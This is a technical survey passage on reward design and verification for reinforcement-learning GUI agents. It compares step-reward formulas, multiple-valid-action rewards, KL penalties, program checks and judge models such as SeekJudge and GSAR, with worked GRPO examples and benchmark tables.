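$$S_t + 0.5\max(S_t - S_{\text{best}}, 0) - 0.8\max(S_{\text{best}} - S_t, 0)$$

so a zoom that spoils a good click costs more than an equally large improvement earns. Without the zoom, the 3B model's score fell from 46.4% to 37.0%. Changing the balance between the click and IoU rewards moved it by 0.7 points at most.

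## How is one step of a recorded task rewarded?

The model receives a recorded screenshot, an instruction and the earlier actions, and writes several answers, often eight. A formula gives each answer a step reward by comparing it with the demonstrator's action, and these rewards form a GRPO group.

The recordings in AndroidControl come with two kinds of instruction. A high-level instruction gives the goal of the whole task, while a low-level instruction describes only the next step, such as "tap the number field". Usually only one action is correct under a low-level instruction, but several may be correct under a high-level one.

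### Format, type and value

The usual step reward is a sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{value}}$$

The format term is 1 if the model lays out its reasoning and answer as the prompt requires. The type term is 1 if the model picks the same kind of action as the demonstrator, such as a click or a scroll. The value term covers the action's details, such as where to click, what to type, or which way to scroll.

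In *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the value term is a hit reward that applies only to clicks. The model's answer has no field for typed text or scroll direction, so "scroll" earns the same reward whichever way the page should move. Lu, Chai and colleagues trained the model on only 136 examples with low-level instructions, all of which it had got wrong before training.

In *GUI-R1*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a reward term for typed text and weight format and accuracy separately. Half of their 3,000 examples have high-level instructions. They chose the examples by having a 7B model answer each candidate ten times and discarding those it always got right or always got wrong, which would have given no training signal under GRPO.

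The third version, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, also requires the exact scroll direction, and it pays 1 − *d* for a click, where *d* is the distance from the recorded point. (The paper is mainly about how much of the earlier screens and actions an agent should see.)

GUI-R1 and HiconAgent accept typed text if its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the typed words that appear in the recording) and recall (the share of the recorded words that the model typed). If the demonstrator typed "Ana Ruiz" and the model types "Ana", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, so the model gets the full text reward. "Ana Lopez" has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and gets no reward. In longer text, one wrong word doesn't reduce the reward. For example, "Dinner with Ana on Friday" scores 0.8 against "Dinner with Ana on Thursday".

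### Scoring three answers by hand

Suppose the contact form is open on a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels and the demonstrator tapped the middle of the number field, at (540, 960). The model gives three well-formatted answers. The first taps the number field at (600, 970), which is correct. The second taps the email field at (540, 1160), which is the right type of action in the wrong place. The third presses Back, which is the wrong type of action.

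UI-R1's sum gives the correct tap 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the email tap 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Back gets 1 for its format. HiconAgent's paper doesn't specify how *d* is scaled. If *d* is measured in fractions of the screen's width and height, it is 0.056 for the correct tap and 0.083 for the email tap. HiconAgent's reward is then 2.94 for the correct tap, 2.92 for the email tap, and 1 for Back.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from GTA1's) multiplies the terms for type, text and click position instead of adding them, so a mistake in any one makes the product zero. The product counts for 90% of the reward and format for 10%. The correct tap gets 1, and the other two answers get 0.1 each for format.

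As a GRPO group, the three answers have these advantages:

| Reward | Number field | Email field | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1, sum with a hit reward | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| HiconAgent, sum with 1 − *d* | +0.72 | +0.69 | −1.41 |
| GUI-Libra, product | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

HiconAgent's formula reinforces tapping the wrong field almost as strongly as tapping the right one, because neighbouring fields are close together relative to the screen's size. The product discourages tapping the wrong field as much as it discourages pressing Back.

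Partial credit is useful when no answer in the group is fully right. If the group contained only the email tap and Back, the product would give both the same reward and the model would learn nothing. Either sum would favour the tap, but that would teach the model to tap the email field, which is still a mistake. *UI-MOPD* (2026) gives partial credit only for producing a readable, valid action. A full match earns 1, a valid action with any mistake earns −0.5, and an unreadable or invalid action earns −1.

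The matching rules are often loose. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) accepts a click within 5% of the screen's width and height (54 pixels across and 120 down on this phone). It also accepts any typed text, so a wrong phone number would earn the full reward. *MAGA* (2026) allows a click to be off by up to 7% of the screen's shorter side (76 pixels here) and uses the F1 rule for text.

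Yang and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates recorded in AndroidControl were wrong. For their training data, they had a larger model draw a box around the element each step described, and kept the step only if the recorded tap fell inside the box.

### Labels from pairs of screens

Writing an instruction for every recorded task is slow and expensive. *GUI-Shift* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does without instructions by showing the model two screenshots from the same recording and asking which action led from the first towards the second. The recording already contains the answer, so a program can produce training data by exploring apps on its own.

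If the first screenshot shows an empty contact form and the next one shows the same form with a cursor in the number field, the answer is a tap on that field. The two screenshots can also be several actions apart, but the model still has to name only the first action. A recording of *N* screenshots gives *N* − *K* pairs that are *K* actions apart.

Gao and colleagues train with GRPO, using a rule-based reward for matching the recorded action. They keep only the pairs for which the model's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. They report gains of up to 11.2% across four models and five tests.

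The second screenshot makes the demonstrator's intent much clearer, especially when *K* is 1. When *K* is 4, several sequences of actions may lead to that screenshot, and the recording again contains only one of them. In real use, the agent gets an instruction from a user instead of a screenshot of the finished work, so the model has to learn to understand goals some other way.

### Several right actions, one recording

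Suppose the task is "Turn on the dark theme" and the phone's Settings app is open, with a search box at the top and a menu below it. The demonstrator tapped Display in the menu, but typing "dark theme" into the search box would have worked as well.

Suppose three of the model's eight answers tap Display, four tap the search box and one taps Battery. Only the Display taps match the recording, so each gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five answers gets −0.77. The update discourages each search box tap as much as the Battery tap, which is wrong. This happens with both UI-R1's sum and GUI-Libra's product, because both give the search box and Battery the same score.

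This also distorts testing, because the usual measure, step success rate, counts a step as correct only if the action and its details match the recording. A model that always searches would fail this step every time, even if it turned on the dark theme on every real phone.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, measured how much training suffers when only one route to the goal is rewarded. They trained a 4B model by live practice in MobileGym, a set of simulated phone apps that run in a browser. One version of the model was rewarded whenever it reached the goal, and the other only if it also followed a reference sequence of operations. The apps still allowed every route in both cases, so only the reward differed.

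The untrained model completed 38.71% of 465 test attempts. Training that accepted any valid route raised this to 51.61%, compared with 41.08% when only one route was accepted. The restriction removed about four fifths of the gain. The experiment used whole attempts on running apps, so it doesn't test recorded-step training directly, but it isolates the same fault.

For example, in one group from their training run, the task was to delete an alarm. Six of the eight attempts succeeded through the alarm's edit sheet, one succeeded with a long press, and one failed. Only the long press matched the reference, so it got an advantage of +2.475, while the other six successes got −0.354 each, the same as the failure. Under the ordinary goal reward, all seven successes would have got +0.354.

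The direct remedy is to record more than one right answer. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, had people verify a set of valid actions for each screen, such as double-clicking a file or selecting it and pressing Enter. The reward compares the model's answer with every action in the set and keeps the best match:

$$R(a) = \max_{a^* \in \mathcal{A}^*} \phi(a, a^*)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^*$ is the verified set and $\phi$ is a weighted average of the scores for type, position and text. In the Settings example, the search box and Display would both earn the full score.

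They tested this on OSWorld with a 2B model that had reached a success rate of 11.56% after training by a teacher model. GRPO with one accepted action per screen cut that rate to 6.56%, close to the 6.04% the model had before any training. Accepting the full set of valid actions gave 11.84%, hardly better than 11.56%, so this change by itself mostly prevented harm. Adding a reward for the quality of the model's plan raised the rate to 13.24%, compared with 8.13% for the same plan reward and a single accepted action. These rates are averages over five runs. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro barely changed, so the single-answer reward seems to have damaged the model's choice of action and not its ability to locate targets on the screen.

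The set also takes a lot of human work to build (LiteGUI has 11,000 such annotations), and it can never be complete. Wu and colleagues call it a finite approximation.

*UI-S1* (2025) addresses another problem with training on recordings, which is that the model normally continues from the demonstrator's history instead of its own. In UI-S1, the model works through a whole recording with its own earlier answers in the history. If an answer doesn't match the recording, the algorithm patches it and continues with the next recorded screen. After a fixed number of patches, the next mismatch ends the rollout. A valid alternative, such as tapping the search box, still counts as a mismatch and uses up a patch.

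### Why a good step score may not finish tasks

If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, a ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time, so a 5-point gap between two models in step success becomes a 25-point gap in task success. *UItron* (2025) reports this pattern on recorded tasks, where models with similar step success rates differed much more in task success.

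That calculation is too strict for a live agent because any mismatch with the recording fails the whole task, while on a real phone the agent can go back and try again or finish by another route. It is also too lenient because after every mistake the agent is still shown the correct next screen from the recording, which doesn't happen on a real phone.

Yang and colleagues put both problems into one inequality. They call the step reward *partially verifiable*: a match proves that the action was valid, but a mismatch doesn't prove that it was invalid. Their bound on the probability $J$ that a live agent completes its task is

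$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

$M$ is the step score, the probability of choosing the recorded action on a recorded screen. $\eta$ is the probability of choosing a valid action that nobody recorded, so the bracket is the probability of an invalid action. The live agent lands on any given screen at most $C$ times as often as that screen occurs in the recordings, so an invalid action is at most $C$ times as likely at a live step. If we assume that every failed task contains at least one invalid action, which could happen at any of $H$ steps, the probability of failure is at most the product of $H$, $C$ and the bracket.

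For ten steps with $C$ = 1, $M$ = 0.90 and $\eta$ = 0.08, the bound guarantees at least 80% success. With the same step score but no valid alternatives, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0%. Two models with equal step scores can therefore have very different chances of completing the task.

The bound is nearly useless for predicting live success at current scores. GUI-Libra's 8B model matched 64.3% of the high-level steps in a corrected version of AndroidControl. Over the 20 steps that the team allowed on AndroidWorld, a score like that guarantees a live success rate above zero only if valid alternatives to the recorded actions make up at least 31 of the missing 36 points, even with $C$ at its lowest possible value. The proof also requires every screen that the agent reaches to occur in the recordings, which is no longer true if the agent strays into the call log. The inequality is more useful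 for identifying what can make step scores differ from live success.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

GUI-Libra's first remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model. Some researchers use the same penalty for clicks, but many recent methods drop it. Yang and colleagues argue that it matters more for multi-step tasks because it limits both $C$ and $\eta$. A policy that behaves much like a model trained on demonstrations should visit similar screens and mostly choose the recorded actions.

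If the KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\varepsilon$ on every screen, then

$$\eta \leq \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}, \qquad C \leq C_{\text{ref}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

where $\delta$ is the starting model's average probability of leaving the recorded action, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is its own value of $C$, and $\rho$ is the frequency of the rarest recorded screen. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, the first inequality allows $\eta$ to exceed $\delta$ by no more than 0.1. The second is far too loose to help. Over 20 steps, with a rarest screen that makes up a thousandth of the data, it lets $C$ grow by 4,000.

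The argument for capping $\eta$ is also odd, because a larger $\eta$ is good for the user. It means more valid actions, and it raises the guaranteed success rate in the first bound. Capping $\eta$ makes the step score easier to interpret but doesn't by itself make the agent better, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

The team trained 3B and 7B models with and without the penalty, scored the intermediate checkpoints on recorded AndroidControl steps and on live AndroidWorld tasks, and correlated the two scores. The Pearson correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it, and the rank correlation was 0.83 with it and 0.53 without. The training reward rose similarly in both cases, but without the penalty the test scores fell noticeably during training.

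This is decent evidence that the penalty keeps the step score informative, but the numbers are less precise than they look. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they aren't independent observations. Mixing two model sizes can also raise a correlation because the larger model does better on both tests.

### Softening the punishment for a mismatch

The second remedy follows from the one-sided nature of the reward. If a match is reliable and a mismatch is doubtful, the update should trust the matches more. GUI-Libra leaves positive advantages alone and multiplies the negative ones by

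$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat{p},\ 1)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group that matched the recording, and $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ are settings. With a positive $\kappa$, mismatches count for less when few answers match. The idea is that if nearly all the answers agree with the recording, the odd one out is probably wrong, but if few do, some of the others may be valid alternatives.

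In the Settings example, three of the eight answers matched. With $\lambda_0$ = 0.5 and $\kappa$ = 1 (chosen for illustration), $\lambda$ is 0.875 and the penalty for the search box shrinks from −0.77 to −0.68. If only one answer had matched, $\lambda$ would be 0.625 and the penalty would shrink from −0.38 to −0.24. The formula cannot distinguish Battery from the search box, so both get the same discount. A low match rate may also mean that the step is hard and most of the answers are wrong.

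For the 4B model, this scaling raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6%, a difference of about four tasks. Success on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of locally hosted websites, rose from 22.2% to 24.4%. Accuracy on high-level AndroidControl steps rose from 59.8% to 62.3%, while accuracy on low-level steps fell from 87.7% to 86.4%. This pattern is consistent with the method helping where several actions are valid, but the differences are small, and Yang and colleagues say the method is sensitive to its settings.

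### What GUI-Libra gained, and from what

The full recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on 81,000 recorded steps with written reasoning. Some of the examples omit the reasoning, and the loss gives extra weight to the action and its coordinates, so that long reasoning doesn't spoil the model's aim. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 recorded steps follows. The agent never practises on a live device, but the team tested it on live ones:

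| Test | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 27.0% → 42.6% (+15.6) | 30.4% → 42.6% (+12.2) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 21.7% → 25.7% (+4.0) | 19.3% → 28.0% (+8.7) |
| WebArena-Lite-v2 | 11.9% → 24.4% (+12.5) | 15.3% → 26.6% (+11.3) |

So training on recorded steps can improve live performance considerably, despite the faults in its reward. However, some of the AndroidWorld gain was possible without training the model, since adding a module that summarises each step raised the untrained 8B model from 30.4% to 39.1%.

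The Online-Mind2Web figures are averages over two judge models whose results differ considerably. For the trained 8B model, the success rate was 19.3% under one judge and 36.7% under the other. Under both judges, the trained model scored between 8 and 9 points higher than the untrained model, so the improvement is more believable than the absolute success rate.

An ablation on the 3B model separates the effects of the training stages. The step scores below come from corrected versions of AndroidControl (high-level instructions) and Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks.

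| 3B model | AndroidControl steps | Mind2Web steps | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.4% | 23.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 45.7% | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| GUI-Libra's SFT | 44.5% | 32.0% | 13.0% |
| The same, then RL without KL penalty | 49.8% | 43.8% | 21.7% |
| RL with KL penalty of 0.001 | 55.8% | 42.7% | 25.2% |
| RL with KL penalty of 0.01 | 51.5% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
| RL with KL penalty of 0.05 | 49.8% | 41.4% | 20.0% |
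| RL with KL penalty of 0.001, no reasoning in training or testing | 48.7% | 43.4% | 12.2% |

Reinforcement learning accounted for 12.2 of the 21.7 points that the 3B model gained on AndroidWorld, and the modified SFT accounted for most of the rest. The best KL penalty added 3.5 points, again about four tasks, and stronger penalties did no better than no penalty. This is weak evidence that the penalty improves live success, weaker than the evidence for its effect on the correlation.

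The table also has two comparisons in which the model with the higher step score completed fewer tasks. GUI-Libra's SFT scored slightly worse than ordinary SFT on AndroidControl steps but completed more than twice as many AndroidWorld tasks. Removing the reasoning slightly raised the score on Mind2Web steps but halved success on AndroidWorld.

Adding 20,000 click-training (grounding) examples to the reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.3% to 61.4% but lowered its accuracy on Mind2Web steps from 49.1% to 43.9%. The 8B model also became better at locating targets, but its accuracy on high-level AndroidControl steps fell from 65.6% to 61.7%.

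## How can a program or a model tell that a task was completed?

A training run produces thousands of attempts, too many for people to check, so the verifier that decides whether each one succeeded is nearly always a program or a model. A program checks the files, databases and settings after the attempt. It takes little computing time, but someone has to write it, and it needs access to the app's data. A judge model reads the screenshots and actions. It can assess any task whose result shows on the screen, but its accuracy varies widely and every verdict takes computing time.

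A verifier can err by accepting a failed rollout (a false positive) or rejecting a successful one (a false negative). Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful rollouts that the verifier accepts.

### Checking the device

One of AndroidWorld's tasks is to send a given text message to a given phone number. Rawles and colleagues publish the check as pseudocode, and it works like this:

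1. The program draws a random number and message, puts them into the instruction, and empties the phone's message database.
2. The agent makes its attempt.
3. The program reads the message database through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool with access to the phone's files and app data. If it finds a message with the right number and the right text, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The program empties the database again.

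Emptying the database at the start ensures that a message from an earlier attempt can't earn the reward. AndroidWorld also queries a database to check whether the phone has a contact named Ana Ruiz. The pseudocode only checks for the right message, so an agent that also texted a stranger would pass.

Some results, such as a paused stopwatch or a contact form that the agent had to fill in without saving, aren't stored where the program can easily check them, so it reads the list of elements on the screen instead. If the task is a question, the program compares the agent's answer with one computed from data that the program placed in the app beforehand. A few tasks combine two goals and give half the reward for each.

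The main drawback is the human labour required, because the check for each template has to work for any values in the blanks. Six volunteers with programming skills found more than 30 bugs while AndroidWorld was in development. The range of apps is also limited, because Rawles and colleagues chose ones that need no login and keep their data on the device, which rules out most banking and shopping apps.

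### Errors in program checks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, a paper about a phone agent that keeps notes on how apps work, list 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks as problematic. They attribute only four of these to validation:

- In one expense task, the set-up adds the word "Reimbursable" to the text, but the check expects the text without it.
- When the agent merges notes, the app adds a file extension to the name, and the check looks for the name without one.
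- When the agent adds a header to a note, the check requires blank lines at the end that the task doesn't call for.
- A recipe task sometimes asks the agent to delete recipes containing an ingredient that no recipe has.

The fourth is really a fault in the task generator. Three more of the 13 tasks fail because the video player or the emulator hangs. In the other six, the information is so hard to reach that agents usually run out of steps. For example, an agent may have to open every song in a playlist to add up the durations.

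Some of the 13 flawed tasks can still be completed. Wang and colleagues cite a success rate of 97.4%, or 113 of 116 tasks, for the leading agent on AndroidWorld. Unless that agent ran on a corrected version, it must have completed at least ten of the 13. Their own agent's scores with and without the 13 tasks imply that it completed two of them.

A check that rejects only some correct results does more harm in training than one that rejects them all. It discourages good attempts, as does a reward that accepts only one route. Rejecting every correct result does little harm because every attempt in the group then gets a reward of zero.

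In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors on a larger scale. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rejudge about 1,000 rollouts that programs had already scored. The verdicts differed on 71 rollouts, and a person who didn't know the source of each verdict sided with Codex on 48 of them. The programs were therefore wrong on about 5% of all the rollouts, and possibly more, since nobody rechecked those on which the verdicts agreed.

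Program checks also go out of date. Wan and colleagues point out that an app update can break the code that reads the app's data. On live websites, the stored answer can become wrong, for instance when a company appoints a new chief executive.

### WebGym's rubric

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly 300,000 tasks on live websites. An outside program can't read these websites' databases, so a judge model determines the reward using a rubric, a list of facts that must be true if the task is complete.

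GPT-4o writes the rubric from the task description and sorts the facts into groups. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. Its rubric has two facts about whether the concert qualifies, three about the pianist and four about the event, such as the date and the venue. The number of facts, here nine, is also the task's difficulty level. Smaller combinations of the groups become easier tasks, such as finding only the pianist's details.

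After an attempt, GPT-4o picks out the screenshots that contain relevant evidence, leaving out detours and advertisements. It then checks each fact against those screenshots and the agent's final answer. The reward is 1 if every fact holds and 0 otherwise. If the original task came with a reference answer, that answer overrides GPT-4o's judgment.

Requiring every fact to hold makes the judge strict. Suppose it recognises a true fact 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It then accepts 91% of successful rollouts on a task with three facts, but only 76% on a task with nine. False positives become rarer, because the judge accepts a failed rollout only if it wrongly accepts every fact that doesn't hold.

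Bai and colleagues tested the rubric on 80 rollouts that people had labelled. All three judge models they tried (GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-27B) had higher accuracy and precision with the rubric than with the task description alone. GPT-4o gained the most precision and lost the most recall, because some rubrics required more than the task did.

The sample is small: WebGym's evaluator had accepted only about half of the 80 rollouts, so a single rollout moves its precision by about 2.5 points. The sample probably also overstates the evaluator's recall. Bai and colleagues balanced accepted and rejected rollouts, although the untrained agent fails most tasks, so the sample underrepresents rejected rollouts, which include all the missed successes.

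### How well do verifiers agree with people?

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a broader test. It consists of rollouts by web agents that people have labelled as successes or failures. Wan and colleagues compare several verifiers on it, taking some of the figures from earlier papers:

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
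| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 42.4% |
| World-State-Model, 7B | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| SeekJudge with untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.3% | 90.1% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |

The program checks have the highest precision but reject 44% of the rollouts that people count as successes. This makes them a poor ground truth for web tasks, where a correct answer can take many forms. Most of the judge models are also too strict. The untrained version of SeekJudge is too lenient, since more than half of the rollouts it accepts are failures.

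People don't always agree with one another either. Wan and colleagues built a second test, CUAStepBench, from 278 rollouts in 177 applications, and deliberately kept cases whose outcome was hard to determine. An independent expert who saw the same screenshots and actions as the judges matched the final labels 80.9% of the time.

### Giving the judge an answer key

A judge usually has to work out from the instruction what a finished task should look like. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a reference screenshot of the finished task. GPT-4o attempts each training task, and a filter keeps the runs that appear to have succeeded. The final screenshot of one of these runs becomes the reference, and a model marks the elements on it that matter, which for the contact task would be the name Ana Ruiz and her number. For some of the harder tasks, people complete the task by hand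 to obtain a reference.

During training, the judge sees the current screen, the agent's earlier actions and the marked reference, and decides whether the task is complete. Zhang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 AndroidWorld rollouts, using AndroidWorld's own checks as the truth. The table shows the accuracy of different judge models:

| What the judge sees besides the current screen | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
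|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions only (StepCritic) | 64.4% | 76.8% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| Marked reference only | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Both (GSAR) | 90.2% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 92.7% |

The 8B model with the reference is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. Most of the benefit comes from the screenshot itself, since the 32B model still scores 90.5% without the marks.

The references also contain errors. GPT-4o marked the right elements in 91.5% of 82 tasks, but that figure includes 15 deletion tasks that Zhang and colleagues automatically counted as correct because the deleted item was no longer there to mark. On the other 67 tasks, GPT-4o was right about 90% of the time. Each reference also shows only one finished state, so the judge may reject an attempt that reached the goal in another form. On tasks that ask a question, the judge may accept an attempt before the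 agent has given the answer.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same agent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, with each kind of reward on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on all 116. Its success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR and to 32.8% with the program checks. The agent trained with program checks completed about three more tasks than the one trained with GSAR, and the test included the 42 training tasks.

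GSAR was also faster, taking 2,342 seconds of rollout time per training step compared with 2,755 for the programs. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues checked for success after every action, and each check had to query the device. Running a program only once, at the end of the attempt, would add much less time.

Their other experiment, on 86 tasks of their own, was less encouraging. Half of the tasks were used for training. Success rose by 23.2% on that half but only 8.1% on the full set. If these are percentage points, the agent completed about ten more training tasks but only about seven more overall, so it must have completed about three fewer in the other half.

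### Searching a rollout for evidence

The extra screenshots in a long rollout can also make a judge less precise. Wan and colleagues took 123 rollouts whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot, and always showed the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same rollout, the precision of CUAJudge, an existing judge, fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the judge was apparently distracted by the content of the other screenshots rather than affected by the length of the input.

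SeekJudge therefore never looks at more than two screenshots at once. It uses one model in four roles:

- *Condense* compares the screens before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines of text.
- *Ground* works out which element each click hit, so that "click 128, 453" becomes "clicked Save".
- *Seek* reads the resulting timeline. If the text doesn't settle the outcome, it chooses a screenshot and asks a question about it.
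- *Analyze* sees only that screenshot and that question, and returns an answer.

For the contact task, the timeline might show that the agent typed a number and pressed Save. Seek could then generate a question about which number appears on the saved contact. If the answer is 555-0124 instead of 555-0142, the attempt has failed. Seek can run up to eight rounds of questions before it must output a verdict.

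The verdict is more detailed than a yes or no. Seek scores the rollout from 0 to 100 on seven measures, including progress towards the goal and the strength of the evidence for success and for failure. It also assigns each step to one of nine classes. A small statistical model turns the measures into a single score for the rollout, and a fixed table written by people turns each class into a step score. The training reward for rollout $i$ is

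$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

where $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ is the score for the whole rollout, $S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$ is the score for step $k$, and $N_i$ is the number of steps. The reward is therefore the rollout's score plus twice the average step score. Two failed attempts can earn different rewards, so GRPO can learn from a group in which nothing succeeded.

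Wan and colleagues first ran this procedure with larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 10,905 tasks, then trained a 9B model to imitate the results. The 9B model's F1 score on CUAStepBench is 74.2%, compared with 68.5% for CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini, 77.9% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 82.2% for the human expert. Codex had some advantage because it had also flagged suspicious labels for people to review while the benchmark was being built.

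SeekJudge is much weaker at judging single steps. CUAStepBench has labels for 5,634 steps, of which about 500 are mistakes. SeekJudge-9B finds 33% of these mistakes, and only 44.5% of the steps it flags are mistakes. CUAJudge has almost the same F1 score on this part of the test.

Low cost is a stronger argument for SeekJudge. It was the cheapest of four judges on the same 43 rollouts, while Codex cost at least about a hundred times as much. With 52 screenshots, its largest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge. SeekJudge can also run Condense and Ground while the agent is still acting. This cut the overhead per round of interaction, mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

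### Can a judge train a better agent than a program?

Wan and colleagues trained two agents on OSWorld tasks with four different rewards. They used tasks from three areas: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system itself. OSWorld's own programs measured success on test tasks that were not used for training:

| Reward used in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
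|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's programs | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

Agents trained with rewards from SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the test than agents trained with rewards from the programs, with a standard error of 1.15 points. This is surprising because the programs also graded the test, which should have given the agents trained on them an advantage. Those agents did do better on the training tasks, but there were only 12 to 24 of these in each area, so the agents may have overfitted to them.

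These results call for caution because the test sets are as small as the training sets, and the estimate of random variation comes from only three pairs of repeated runs. The comparison doesn't include the untrained agents, so it doesn't show how much any of the rewards helped. SeekJudge also wasn't fully independent of the programs, because the statistical model that produces its rollout score was fitted to about 1,000 rollouts that the programs had labelled. When Wan and colleagues replaced that model with one fitted to other data, UI-TARS scored 36.5% on the Impress tasks, compared with 38.8% with the original version and 30.4% with the programs.

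The detailed score doesn't explain all of the advantage. On the same Impress tasks, a yes-or-no version of SeekJudge led to 35.9%. A continuous score without the step term led to 33.6%, and adding the step term raised that to 38.8%. Differences of two or three points between single runs could be chance.

### Using programs and judges together

A developer can also give the two kinds of verifier different jobs. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng, describes an open family of agents trained in this way. During reinforcement learning, a program written for each task scores every attempt for GRPO. The team begins with tasks that the agent completes only some of the time.

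The team uses the judge for what the programs don't cover, mainly when collecting and selecting demonstrations. The judge can use tools to inspect the live workspace as well as the record of the attempt. If the task is to export a PDF with the overdue invoices highlighted, it can examine the saved file, whereas a judge that sees only screenshots depends on what the agent happened to display.

To get enough checking programs, the team starts with tasks that already have one and changes the request, the starting state and the check together. This spreads the effort of writing a check over many tasks, but an error in the original could carry over to the new versions. Demonstrations for the final stage of imitation must also pass a program check, while the broader training before it accepts rollouts judged to be complete.

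### How many rewards are deserved?

A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a judge accepts 85% of successes and 10% of failures, and the agent succeeds on 100 of 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards 85 successes and 90 failures. Only 49% of the rewards go to successful attempts. If the agent succeeds on 500 of the 1,000 attempts, the same judge rewards 425 successes and 50 failures, and 89% of the rewards go to successful attempts.

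This makes judges look almost useless for weak agents, but training can tolerate more error than these figures suggest. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $e_-$ the share of failures that the judge accepts, and $e_+$ the share of successes that it rejects. If mistakes are equally likely on all successes and equally likely on all failures, the average reward is

$$q = e_- + Dp, \qquad D = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

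For this judge, $D$ is 0.75 and the average reward is 0.10 + 0.75$p$. It rises whenever true success rises, so on average the update still points in the right direction. The cost of the mistakes is a weaker signal. In a large GRPO group, the useful part of the update shrinks to this fraction of what a perfect judge would give:

$$D\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

| Agent's success rate | Accepted rollouts that succeeded | Rejected rollouts that succeeded | Strength of the GRPO signal |
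|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 49% | 2% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 89% | 14% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 99% | 60% | 0.54 |

At a success rate of 10%, fewer than half of the rewards go to rollouts that completed the task, but 59% of the signal remains. At 90%, nearly all of the rewards go to rollouts that completed the task, but so did most of the rejected rollouts, and GRPO makes those less likely.

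### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use these error rates to adjust the reward. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimate its error rates on separate tasks and replace its verdict $\tilde r$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{D}$$

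For the judge in the example, an accepted rollout would earn 1.2 and a rejected one −0.13. On average, successful rollouts would then earn 1 and failed ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

They trained the agent UI-TARS with Proximal Policy Optimization, using a separate model for each operating system:

| Test | Untrained | Judge's raw verdict | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
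| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts of a small judge that saw a single screenshot improved the agent on all three tests. (The paper's conclusion says that raw rewards slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, which contradicts its own results table.)

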